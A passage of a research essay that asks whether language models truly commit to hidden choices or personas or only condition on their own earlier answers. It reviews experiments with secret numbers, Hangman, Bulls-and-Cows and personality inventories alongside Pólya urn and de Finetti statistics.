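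The arithmetic in the previous section already guarantees that no run had a choice of its own before the question. The experiment also shows that these models had no overwhelming favorite among the ten options. The third version shows, on a small scale, how the test for persona commitment could mislead. If the spread over the options were even, two reports drawn separately from the same state would agree one time in ten. Once the first report is in the conversation, the second agrees with it almost every time. A researcher who saw only the completed conversations would find a nearly perfect correlation between the two reports and might conclude that the model had remembered a choice it had made before the question.

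The models' explanations had the same problem. When asked why they had picked an option, the models gave reasons for whichever one the sampling had produced. When Shkolnikov put both a choice and a reason into the system prompt, they repeated that reason. A model's explanation of its choice can therefore be made up to fit the text.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) gives a different picture of similar behavior. The researchers had models secretly select one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and then answer a second model's yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked, only in the copy, which target the model had selected. They counted how often the reported target changed from one turn to the next.

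The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, often changed their reports. In the number version, GPT-4o changed its report on 43% of turns, DeepSeek-V3.1 on 38%, Seed-1.6 on 17% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on every turn. With named things, the figures were 23%, 38%, 11% and 12%, in the same order. In most settings, every dialogue contained at least one change. In the number version, turning on reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.1 and Seed-1.6 change their reports more often and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less often, although the temperature settings for some of the reasoning versions were not comparable.

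Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as drift in an internal belief. But they ran the models at temperature zero and without reasoning, so the target reported at each turn is the model's most likely answer given the text so far. Each new question changes that text, so the target could change even if the model held no earlier belief. Shkolnikov repeated the probes and found similar drift when the text contained no choice, and essentially none when it did.

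Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to keep its reported probabilities close to those it gave at the first probe, which cut the changes from 37% of turns to 14%. The training seems to have taught the model to keep the favorite set by the opening text. This makes the model more stable, but it doesn't give the model a secret that varies between runs with the same opening.

A secret number is also an imperfect stand-in for a persona. Nothing in a model's training makes option 8 more natural than option 3, and a yes-or-no answer about option 8 reveals little else about the speaker. With a persona, though, a model may associate caution about money with caution about mountains, so one cautious answer could affect many later ones. Models could therefore be bad at keeping arbitrary secrets but still keep up a character once they have started on one.

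### The number game

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tried to detect hidden choices from the models' answers alone. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a fixed reply confirming that the model had thought of a number, they asked whether it was a particular one, such as 4. They asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate conversations.

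A player who really has a number, and is honest, says yes to exactly one of the ten questions. If the player thinks of 7 in 60% of games, then "Is it 7?" gets a yes in 60% of games. The same holds for the other numbers, and since the player always has exactly one number, the ten rates of yes must add up to one:

P(yes to "Is it 1?") + … + P(yes to "Is it 10?") = 1

Most of the models came nowhere near this. The table gives the sums that Huang and colleagues reported for 15 of the models.

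| Model | Version or release | Sum of the ten rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.085 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.205 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 0.980 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 0.465 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.195 |
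| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.640 |

A sum of zero means that the model answered no to all ten possible numbers. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models answered no because they were judging how likely a guess is to be right, and a guess at one of ten numbers is usually wrong. When models answered yes, they mostly did so for 7. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in about 60% of conversations and to 6 in 20%.

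Huang and colleagues take the failures as evidence that the models lack a persistent hidden state. Their conclusion is right for a standard model because it follows from how the model works, but the sum rule can't establish it. A player with no number in mind could answer yes to each of the ten questions 10% of the time, and the ten rates would add up to exactly one. Because each question is asked in a separate conversation, this player's results would be identical to those of someone who picks a number at random and remembers it.

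A model fails this test when its ten answer probabilities do not fit together. Llama 3.1 8B and the August 2024 GPT-4o nearly passed, although they had no more hidden memory than the models that scored zero. GPT-4o's near-pass was probably luck, since its probabilities summed to 2.18 when the numbers ran from 1 to 3 and to 0.08 when they ran from 1 to 20. A model with a hidden number could also fail by answering dishonestly or by not using the number when it answered.

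A player without a number can even be consistent within a single conversation. If someone asks about 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, the player says yes to the first question with probability 1/10, to the second (after a no) with probability 1/9, to the third with probability 1/8, and always says yes to the tenth if all the others got a no. The chance that the yes comes at the third question is

9/10 × 8/9 × 1/8 = 1/10

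and it is the same for every other number. This player decides on a number only when saying yes, but nobody could discover that from the answers.

### The yes-no game

Huang and colleagues also tested consistency within long conversations. They asked the model to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A trial failed once no object on the researchers' list fitted all the answers. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o got through all 250 questions in 13.5% of 200 trials, and GPT-4o mini never did.

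One of the researchers' own controls suggests that the missing hidden state, which they blame for the contradictions, is not the cause. They told GPT-4o at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on. It no longer needed to remember anything, but it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of trials. Providing only the object raised the success rate to 21%, and providing only the rankings lowered it to 3%.

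Memory seems to be the smaller part of the problem. If the risk of a contradiction were the same at every question, success rates of 13.5% and 27.5% would correspond to risks of about 0.8% and 0.5% per question. These small risks add up over 250 questions, whether or not the player has an object in mind. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes could do much better at this game without gaining any hidden memory.

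### Playing Bulls-and-Cows without a secret

Kocakir and Ugurdag worked out exactly how well a player can do without a secret. In Bulls-and-Cows, the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and the guesser tries to find it. After each guess, the host says how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but in the wrong place. There are only 27,216 possible numbers, so a computer can check which ones remain after every answer.

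In one simulation, the host of a number-guessing game never picked a number in advance. Before each reply, it selected at random one of the numbers that still fit all its previous answers, so it never contradicted itself. It scored the guess against that number and then discarded the number. Games against this host lasted 5.92 guesses on average, exactly as long as games against an honest host, and the lengths varied by the same amount. Mathematically, any given sequence of answers is equally likely from either host. Another host without a number always gave the answer that left the most possibilities open. It never contradicted itself either, but its games were 41% longer.

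A host has to read its history very reliably for this to work. One that ignored its history contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games. One that used it on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. In each game it claimed to have picked a number, and it first contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the guesser said 73685, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right. At the end of four games it named a number that conflicted with most of its answers, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten the number.

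Five games in one language on one account are a small sample, and speaking may be harder for a model than writing. But ChatGPT's early answers narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would, and the problems appeared only when few numbers were left. Results from a short test for persona commitment might likewise look convincing, because ten opinions rarely constrain each other as tightly as ten answers in Bulls-and-Cows. And if a model can use the conversation history well enough to stay consistent with its earlier answers, even a long game can't show whether it had chosen a number at the start.

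### What hidden reasoning changes

Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, often without showing it to the user. This reasoning is also sampled, so two runs can differ before either gives a visible answer. One might contain the thought that a careful adviser would recommend savings, and the other that young people should take risks. Identical text still gives an identical state, but the text now includes the reasoning, where a model can write down a choice that the user never sees. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that such a hidden monologue would let a chatbot play twenty questions properly.

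Whether the choice lasts depends on what happens to the reasoning after the reply. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* with four open-weight models from 2025. The models hosted Hangman, in which a player guesses the letters of a secret word, and a second game in which they played a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model for its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the conversation so far. A model passed if it said yes to the secret it had named and no to the rest. The table shows the share of 50 games that each model passed.

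| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning discarded | Illness, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

Keeping the models' reasoning nearly solved Hangman. It helped Qwen3 32B much less in the illness game, where it tended to reveal the secret. Giving the models a short private notepad, usually under 100 tokens, also worked well when the software made them update it every turn. Four existing memory systems helped little in Hangman, probably because they mainly store what the conversation already contains.

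Splitting the conversation is a better test than the sum rule, because a model can't look at one copy while answering in another. But a model could still pass without any private memory if it used the same secret word, such as "jazz", in every game. Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that a model with only the visible conversation can't both keep a secret open and answer consistently with it. The proof compares two games with the same text but different secrets, which a model that always used "jazz" would never produce. It therefore applies only to secrets that vary between games with the same text, just as the earlier argument applies only to personas that vary between runs.

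Reasoning can also make a model look committed when it isn't. In a third experiment by Huang and colleagues, models had to think of four numbers, then shuffle and remove them by following instructions, as in a card trick. If they followed the steps correctly, the last remaining number would match one they had set aside earlier. Without reasoning, most models succeeded in under 6% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it replies, succeeded in all 150. But the replies to the earlier instructions were scripted, and DeepSeek-R1's answers matched because it could invent four numbers at the final question and work through the whole trick then.

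Providers have recently changed what they do with the reasoning. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of its current developer documentation, lists the models whose earlier reasoning stays in the context by default, including every Opus model from version 4.5 on, every Sonnet model from version 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5, and all the Fable and Mythos models. The default for older Opus and Sonnet models, and for Haiku models up to 4.5, is to remove it. Developers can override either default.

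OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which the visible text carries over from step to step but the reasoning does not. GPT-5.6 introduced a setting that controls whether earlier reasoning is reused, and OpenAI also lists it for GPT-6 Astra. Developers using models with this setting can ask for the reasoning from all earlier turns to be reused. Consumer apps may handle reasoning differently, and Kocakir and Ugurdag found no documentation of whether ChatGPT's voice mode keeps any reasoning between turns.

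These settings matter as much as the temperature in a test of persona commitment. If the software discards the reasoning after each reply, the reasoning can influence that reply, but only the visible reply is passed on to the next question, so removing the visible replies still removes the correlation. If the software keeps the reasoning, a correlation can remain after the researcher removes every visible answer, because the model may have written down a persona, or just its earlier answers, in reasoning the user can't see. With an open-weight model, the researcher can read the reasoning to find out which. OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form, so a researcher can include it with the next question or leave it out, but can't read it.

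## Can correlation tell a chosen persona from answers that reinforce themselves?

A researcher who has only a table of a model's answers, and no access to the model, may not be able to tell why the answers within each run are correlated. The model may have chosen a persona at the start of each run, written the choice in hidden reasoning, and followed it to the end. Or it may never have made a choice, and each answer made similar answers more likely. A model without private text can only work in the second way. In many cases the two mechanisms produce exactly the same data, so collecting more runs doesn't help.

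### An urn with two balls

The standard example is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn contains one ball marked "yes" and one marked "no". We draw a ball at random, record the answer, and put the ball back together with a new ball of the same kind. The first answer is yes with probability 1/2. After a yes, the urn holds two yes balls and one no ball, so the second answer is yes with probability 2/3. The chance of two yeses is

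1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

Now replace the urn with a persona. At the start of each run, we draw a number p evenly from between 0 and 1, and the persona says yes to every question with probability p. For a given p, the chance of two yeses is p², and the average over all values of p is

∫₀¹ p² dp = 1/3

Under both mechanisms, half of all answers are yes, so the covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Dividing by the variance of 1/4 gives a correlation of 1/3 in both cases.

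The two mechanisms match for runs of any length. Under either one, a particular sequence of n answers containing k yeses has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, so yes-yes-no has a probability of 1/12. With ten questions, both make every total from zero to ten yeses equally likely and give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83. No statistic computed from the answers can separate the mechanisms, because, as *Exchangeable Urn Processes* (Hill, Lane and Sudderth, 1985) puts it, the two processes have "precisely the same distribution". An urn that starts with other numbers of balls also has a matching persona mixture, in which p follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of yes and no balls. If the urn starts with five of each, p is usually fairly close to one half.

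Other persona mixtures have imitators too, though the imitator may need a more complicated rule than adding a ball. Suppose a model treats its earlier answers as evidence about which persona is speaking. It gives its next answer with probability

P(next yes | answers so far) = Σ_z q(z | answers so far) · p(z)

where p(z) is the chance that persona z says yes, and q(z | answers so far) is the weight that Bayes' rule gives to persona z after those answers. These are the conditional probabilities of the persona mixture itself. A model that samples from them one answer at a time therefore produces every sequence as often as a model that drew its persona beforehand.

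The table shows the chance that the next answer is yes in two examples. The first is the urn, which gives the same chances as a persona whose p is drawn uniformly. The second is the pair of personas from earlier sections, which say yes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

| Answers so far | Urn or evenly drawn p | Two personas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Yes | 67% | 82% |
| Yes, yes | 75% | 89% |
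| Yes, no | 50% | 50% |
| Yes, yes, no | 60% | 82% |

With enough data, we could tell the two columns apart, but we could not tell whether the probabilities in a column came from a persona drawn in advance or from a model reading its own earlier answers.

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this imitation with small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. For each training sequence, the researchers drew a hidden rule, such as a set of probabilities for the symbols, and generated the symbols from it. The transformers saw only the symbols. A trained transformer then wrote 5,000 sequences of 2,000 symbols without a prompt, and the researchers measured how often each symbol appeared in each sequence. The frequencies varied between sequences much as the hidden rules had. The transformer behaved as though it had drawn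 a rule for each sequence, although it only predicted the next symbol from the earlier ones.

### De Finetti's theorem

A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti covers the opposite direction. It identifies which sequences of answers we can describe as a persona mixture, whatever process produced them. The condition is that the answers are exchangeable, meaning that a sequence has the same probability in whatever order its answers come. Yes-yes-no must be as likely as yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes. If this holds for sequences of every length, there is a distribution π over yes-probabilities θ such that

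P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ)

where k is the number of yeses among the n answers. In words, the answers look exactly as if someone had drawn a yes-probability once and then tossed a coin with that probability for every answer. The Pólya urn satisfies the condition, and its π is the even distribution.

The theorem guarantees that such a description exists, but not that anything in the model corresponds to θ. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) apply the theorem to models that predict sequences. They conclude that, under exchangeability, generating answers one by one is equivalent to drawing the hidden quantity and then answering from it.

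The theorem's length requirement matters. If we draw both balls from the two-ball urn without replacement, yes-no and no-yes are equally likely, so the two answers are exchangeable. But the answers always differ, and no drawn value of θ could guarantee that. The theorem doesn't apply because the sequence can't continue once the urn is empty.

A test for persona commitment also uses different questions, and a question that gets 90% yeses isn't interchangeable with one that gets 50%. The natural counterpart of exchangeability is that reordering the questions doesn't change the joint probabilities of the answers. If the order never varies, a persona mixture can fit any table. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and we could invent a persona for each set that always gives those answers, although such a description would be useless. To make a persona mixture refutable,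 a researcher has to vary the order or limit what counts as a persona.

### Accidents, goals and jobs

Statisticians met this problem a century ago when they studied accidents at work. Some workers had many more accidents than chance would predict. One accident might make the next more likely (true contagion), or some workers might be more accident-prone from the start (apparent contagion). In *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, Feller explains that a distribution derived from Pólya's urn fits both explanations. Greenwood and Yule had derived the same distribution in 1920 by giving each worker a constant accident rate and letting the rates vary between workers. Feller objected that researchers were nevertheless used to inferring true contagion whenever the distribution fitted well, which a good fit doesn't justify.

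Feller's other example is the numbers of goals in individual football games, which look contagious. This might be because a goal encourages a team to score again, or because some teams are better. Feller thought a combination of the two would usually be closest to the truth, which seems a sensible starting point for language models too. In *Accident Proneness*, Kemp and Kemp (2005) review five competing models of accidents and report that attempts to identify the right one, in order to prevent accidents, were largely ineffective.

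Economists ask the same question about unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes true state dependence, in which being unemployed itself changes a person's later chances of unemployment, from spurious state dependence, in which lasting differences between people produce the pattern. A temporary jobs program can lower unemployment for years if unemployment damages people's prospects, but its effect ends with the program if people only differ in how prone they are to lose work.

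Heckman credits *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness. 2. True or False Contagion* (1952), by the statisticians Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman, with showing that researchers need each person's history of events, not just a count. For a language model, the history is the sequence of answers in a run. A researcher who reports only the total number of yeses discards their order, which could help tell a chosen persona from answers that reinforce themselves.

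One of Heckman's methods is to predict whether a woman works this year from how much she worked before, while giving each woman her own baseline. If past work still predicts present work after this adjustment, experience seems to matter. Heckman fitted a more general model to data on married women and found that past employment had an effect on women past their childbearing years and a weak effect on younger ones. Methods that didn't properly account for differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect.

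We could use the same regression on a language model by giving each run its own baseline, but it would miss the reinforcement in a Pólya urn. In a long run, the share of yes balls settles near some value, and given that value the answers are independent. The regression would therefore attribute all the correlation between answers to fixed differences between runs, although every run started with the same two balls. With only ten answers per run, it would also be biased, because an answer above the run's average forces the others to average below it.

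Heckman could find state dependence from the order of events because work history needn't behave like a Pólya urn. In the urn Heckman uses to illustrate state dependence, drawing a red ball adds more red balls, but drawing a black one adds nothing. If this urn starts with one ball of each color and gains one red ball after each red draw, red-then-black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and black-then-red has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

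The contents of another of Heckman's urns change at random between draws, regardless of what is drawn. The counterpart in a language model would be a persona that drifts during a conversation. Neighboring answers would then correlate more strongly than distant ones, even without reinforcement.

### Which kinds of reinforcement leave a trace

Most forms of reinforcement depend on order. Hill and colleagues studied urns in which the chance of adding a yes ball is a function f of the current share of yes balls. They proved that only three kinds are exchangeable, meaning that reordering a sequence of answers doesn't change its probability. In the Pólya urn, the chance equals the share. When f is constant, the answers are independent. In the third kind, every answer copies the first.

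We can represent an unusually influential first answer with a two-ball urn in which the first draw adds three balls and every later draw adds one. Yes-yes-no then has probability 1/15 and no-yes-yes 1/30. The first answer correlates with each of the next two at 0.60, while those two correlate with each other at 0.47. If the questions are on the same trait and asked in random order, about 350 runs of three questions would usually reveal the difference in how often the two sequences occur. *Some developments of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya sequences* (2025) similarly states that urns that add a random number of balls at each draw are exchangeable only if that number is constant.

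Other departures are much harder to see. Suppose that before each answer the model looks at three balls from the urn, one at a time and replacing each. It follows the majority 90% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. This gives

f(x) = 0.05 + 0.9 × (3x² − 2x³)

where x is the share of yes balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, yes-yes-no appears in 6.8% of runs, and yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes appear in 7.1% each. Detecting so small a difference with three questions would take about 65,000 runs, though longer runs would help.

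Over many long runs, this urn also produces results that look very much like two personas. In *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* (1980), Hill, Lane and Sudderth proved that the share of yes balls always settles at a value where f(x) = x, and that for rules like this one it can't settle where the slope of f is greater than 1. For the majority rule, it settles at about 94% in half the runs and 6% in the other half. A plot of these runs would show two humps, even though every run followed the same rule from the same starting point. Two humps are therefore weaker evidence for two personas than they seem.

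Whether such a split happens depends on how strong the reinforcement is. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a model of recommendations in which a user chooses between two items. If reinforcement grows more slowly than an item's share of past clicks, the clicks even out, but if it grows faster, one item eventually gets all of them.

The theorem can also help rule out simple copying. Hill and colleagues note that no urn of their kind can imitate two equally likely personas with yes-probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The table above suggests why. When a model weighs two such mirror-image personas, its prediction depends on how many more yeses than noes it has given, so it is the same after one yes as after ten yeses and nine noes. An urn's prediction depends on the share of yeses, which is very different in these two cases. If a model's answers closely followed the two-persona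 pattern, a researcher could rule out that it was copying in proportion to its past answers, but not that it was inferring its persona from them.

### Predictions that shouldn't drift

Exchangeability has a consequence that is easier to test than the order of whole sequences. Take the Pólya urn after one yes, when the chance of another yes is 2/3. If we draw again, this chance rises to 3/4 after a yes and falls to 1/2 after a no. On average it stays where it was:

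2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

Reading its own random answers can change a model's predictions in a particular run but shouldn't change them on average. This is called the martingale property. The answers contain no outside information, so a predictable change would mean that the model was treating its own guesses as new evidence. Under the majority rule, the chance of a yes is 71.7% after one yes but averages 72.2% after one more answer, so that urn slightly violates the property.

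Every exchangeable sequence has the martingale property, but so do some sequences that aren't exchangeable. The urn whose first draw adds three balls has this property because the average chance of a yes stays the same, but the order of its answers matters, so it isn't exchangeable. A researcher should check both properties. If the answers are exchangeable and questions about the same trait come in random order, the share of cautious answers should be the same in every position, and the correlation should be the same for every pair of positions.

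Falck, Wang and Holmes (*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, 2024) ran the best-known tests of the property on language models. In the simplest experiment, they gave a model 50 zeros and ones, drawn with a fixed 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of a one, and had it continue the sequence many times. They checked whether the average stayed level along the continuations and whether later changes were unrelated to earlier values. They compared the results with those of an ideal predictor that starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely. This predictor is equivalent to the two-ball Pólya urn after 50 more balls have been added.

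The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Over continuations of 25 symbols, most models stayed within the range expected of the ideal predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more common over 100 symbols. On sequences of 100 numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

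Falck and colleagues concluded that the models' predictions were not Bayesian. The failures are real, but the models are now old and the task was to continue artificial data. The researchers also point out that even a small chance of a slip at each step adds up over a long sequence. GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, possibly because developers had trained the later two to follow instructions. Current assistants' training is even further from plain prediction, which is a reason to repeat the test on them.

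Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied a setting closer to ordinary use. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context and read each option's probability directly from the model. In their main example, Llama's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. Most of this drift disappeared when the context already contained five answers that the model had given separately. Training the models to match their early predictions to their later ones also reduced it.

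This matters for a test of persona commitment because half of a ten-question run falls in the period when Llama drifted. But people rarely ask for a list of answers to one question, and the request seems to have distorted Llama's answers. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked normally. The distribution it settled into after many repeated answers was right only 50% of the time, and adding the five separate answers restored the 78%. Kim and colleagues also note that a level average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, since upward drift in some runs could cancel downward drift in others.

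*Martingale Score* (2025) offers a way to detect that kind of drift by measuring how far a model's change of belief depends on its initial belief. Under the martingale property, the slope of that relationship is zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. In a persona test, entrenchment would suggest that answers reinforce one another more strongly than any fixed mixture of personas allows.

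A violation can also be too small to matter. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that models fail the exact tests but examines how much the failures worsen their predictions. After 256 zeros and ones, Qwen2.5 7B needed only 0.020 bits more per symbol than an ideal predictor, and the 14B version 0.011 bits more. For comparison, recording a fair coin toss takes one bit. The researchers first mixed 1% of random guessing into the models' predictions to avoid zero probabilities. They also show that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same examples improves them, and that the size of the improvement measures how much order matters.

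So a clear failure rules out a mixture of personas that each answer a question with the same probability wherever it appears in the conversation. The model could still have a persona whose answers change as it warms up, gets bored or takes the previous question into account, as people's do. A pass rules out many kinds of reinforcement, but not the Pólya urn or any model that correctly infers a persona from its own answers.

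### Does the difference matter?

If two mechanisms give the same answers with the same probabilities, there may be nothing left to distinguish. Ye and Namkoong follow de Finetti in treating the hidden quantity as a convenient fiction. On this view, being unsure which persona a run has is the same as being unsure how it will answer a long list of future questions. Someone who only wants to know how often an agent will make ten bold decisions in a row can ignore which mechanism is at work, because both give the same figure.

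The mechanism matters once someone edits the conversation. Suppose the two personas have yes-probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a run opens with a yes. A researcher changes that answer to a no before asking the next question. If the model wrote down the first persona in private notes and follows them, the chance that its next answer is yes is still 90%. If the model infers its persona from the conversation, that chance falls from 82% to 18%.

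So in an ordinary model, a chance answer to the first question can influence every later answer. A developer could make an agent more cautious by putting one cautious answer at the start, and a user could make it bolder in the same way. This also affects what an interview with a model can show, because if the interviewer regenerates the first reply, the model may answer the remaining questions as a different persona.

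I think it's still reasonable to call such a run committed if the persona becomes definite after a few answers and then governs the rest. But the Pólya urn produces correlated answers from counts of yeses and noes alone, with nothing that represents caution or boldness. For a model that must read its own answers, the important question is whether it uses them as evidence about a character or merely repeats them.

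## How much of the correlation is copying or anchoring?

A model's earlier answers can affect its later ones (self-conditioning) without leading it to adopt a persona. The model may repeat the letter it chose last time, treat its past answers as examples to imitate, or stay close to an earlier number or verdict (what psychologists call anchoring). All of these make the answers within a run correlate, but they also produce patterns that a persona would not.

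### Three shortcuts and the marks they leave

Suppose ten questions each offer options A and B. The model repeats its previous letter 60% of the time and otherwise picks A or B at random with equal probability. Neighboring answers then correlate at 0.6, answers two places apart at 0.6² = 0.36, and answers three places apart at about 0.22. Cronbach's alpha for the ten answers is 0.77. Psychologists would usually accept that value for a questionnaire of this length, even though no persona is involved.

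If the model keeps one persona throughout the run, its first answer predicts the tenth as accurately as the second. A correlation that fades with distance could come from copying or anchoring, but it could also come from a drifting persona. A more revealing test is to make the cautious option A in half of the questions and B in the other half. A model that merely repeats the same letter will then seem cautious in one half and bold in the other, much as it would with reverse-worded questions.

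Changing the format partway through, for example from ratings to short scenarios, would also stop a model from repeating a letter or a number. But the correlation could then disappear even if copying didn't cause it, because the two formats seem to measure different things. Contreras asked about the same traits in both formats, and across models the two sets of scores correlated at −0.07 on average. Every question came in a fresh conversation, so the models had no earlier answers to copy.

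Imitation is harder to spot. Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt, and the model picks up the pattern without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. Earlier questions and answers in a conversation can work the same way, and the model may pick up that the answers are extreme, or neutral, or nearly always yes. If it follows the proportions so far, it behaves like the Pólya urn, and the order of the answers doesn't reveal the imitation. Their content might, because an imitator can follow any regularity in its examples, including ones that have nothing to do with character. If the earlier answers always chose the cautious option and that option was always the longer one, an imitator may keep choosing the longer option even when it is the bold one.

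Imitation can also make all the answers correlate with one another, whereas people's answers usually correlate in groups. Uniform correlations are only weak evidence of imitation, because models playing assigned personas can produce them too. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that simulated answers to 68 survey questions merged scales that are separate in people's answers. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, many models' groupings matched the human ones by the conventional standard, but for 10 of the 37 models the match was no better than chance, as measured by shuffling the questions.

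Anchoring shifts the average answers. Suppose a model recommends saving 10% of income and keeping 50% of savings in stocks when asked each question separately, but in a conversation its second answer moves a fifth of the way toward its first. The recommended share in stocks then falls to 42% when that question comes second, and the recommended savings rate rises to 18% when the order is reversed. The two answers also correlate, at about 0.24 if they vary by the same amount when asked separately. A persona mixture can produce the same correlation without shifting the averages, because reversing the questions doesn't change how often each persona appears.

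### The CAPE study

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a personality inventory of 120 statements, such as "You take charge". Each model rated each statement on a scale from (A) "Very Accurate" to (E) "Very Inaccurate". In one version, the researchers presented each statement in a new conversation. In the other, they presented all the statements in one conversation, with the earlier statements and answers kept in the context.

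They then tested whether small changes affected the results. For each kind of change, they ran the inventory three times, for example with the options in three different orders, and counted the statements that received the same score in all three runs. They set the temperature to zero except when comparing temperatures. The table gives these counts as percentages, first for statements presented alone and then for statements presented with the history kept.

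| Model | Temperature changed | Option wording changed | Option order changed | Instructions changed | Statements reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 → 72 | 12 → 70 | 12 → 59 | 26 → 21 | 72 → 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71 → 90 | 69 → 93 | 45 → 91 | 53 → 33 | 54 → 85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 90 → 93 | 59 → 76 | 37 → 41 | 46 → 66 | 58 → 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72 → 68 | 25 → 34 | 24 → 43 | 26 → 33 | 28 → 65 |
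| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 → 24 | 39 → 46 | 8 → 26 | 39 → 17 | 55 → 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88 → 94 | 49 → 83 | 33 → 36 | 13 → 77 | 47 → 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46 → 58 | 62 → 37 | 54 → 67 | 43 → 43 | 54 → 63 |

Keeping the history raised agreement in 26 of the 35 comparisons and lowered it in eight. This might look like evidence that a conversation gives a model a steady persona, but agreement between runs is a different quantity from correlation within them. Take a yes-or-no question that gets a yes with probability p. Three separate runs under the same settings all give the same answer with probability

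p³ + (1 − p)³

The formula doesn't take the other questions into account. The two equally likely personas, with yes-probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, give a p of 0.5, and so does a model that tosses a coin at every question. In both cases, three runs agree 25% of the time. Yet the answers within a run correlate at 0.64 for the personas and at zero for the coin.

High agreement can work against the persona test, which needs answers that vary between runs. When GPT-4 Turbo's agreement rose from 71% to 90% across temperatures, its runs had become more alike. Merely repeating its own chance answers wouldn't have this effect, because different runs would start from different answers and repeat those. The history seems to have steered GPT-4 Turbo toward the same way of filling in the questionnaire each time.

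The model answered differently when given each statement alone. Of the four models that Sandhan and colleagues examined more closely, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answers most when the researchers kept the conversation history, followed by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The persona a model shows in a long questionnaire may therefore differ from the one it shows when answering a single question.

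To test how the conversation history affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, the researchers gave it only its most recent answers. As they included more answers, its scores moved toward those it gave with the full history. They concluded that past answers act as examples to imitate. The result shows that the model used its past answers, but a model that inferred a character from them would behave the same way.

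#### A false history

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced every earlier answer in the history with option C, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate". Models normally chose C for two or three of the 120 statements. With the altered history, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to C throughout, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it for about 30 to 35 statements.

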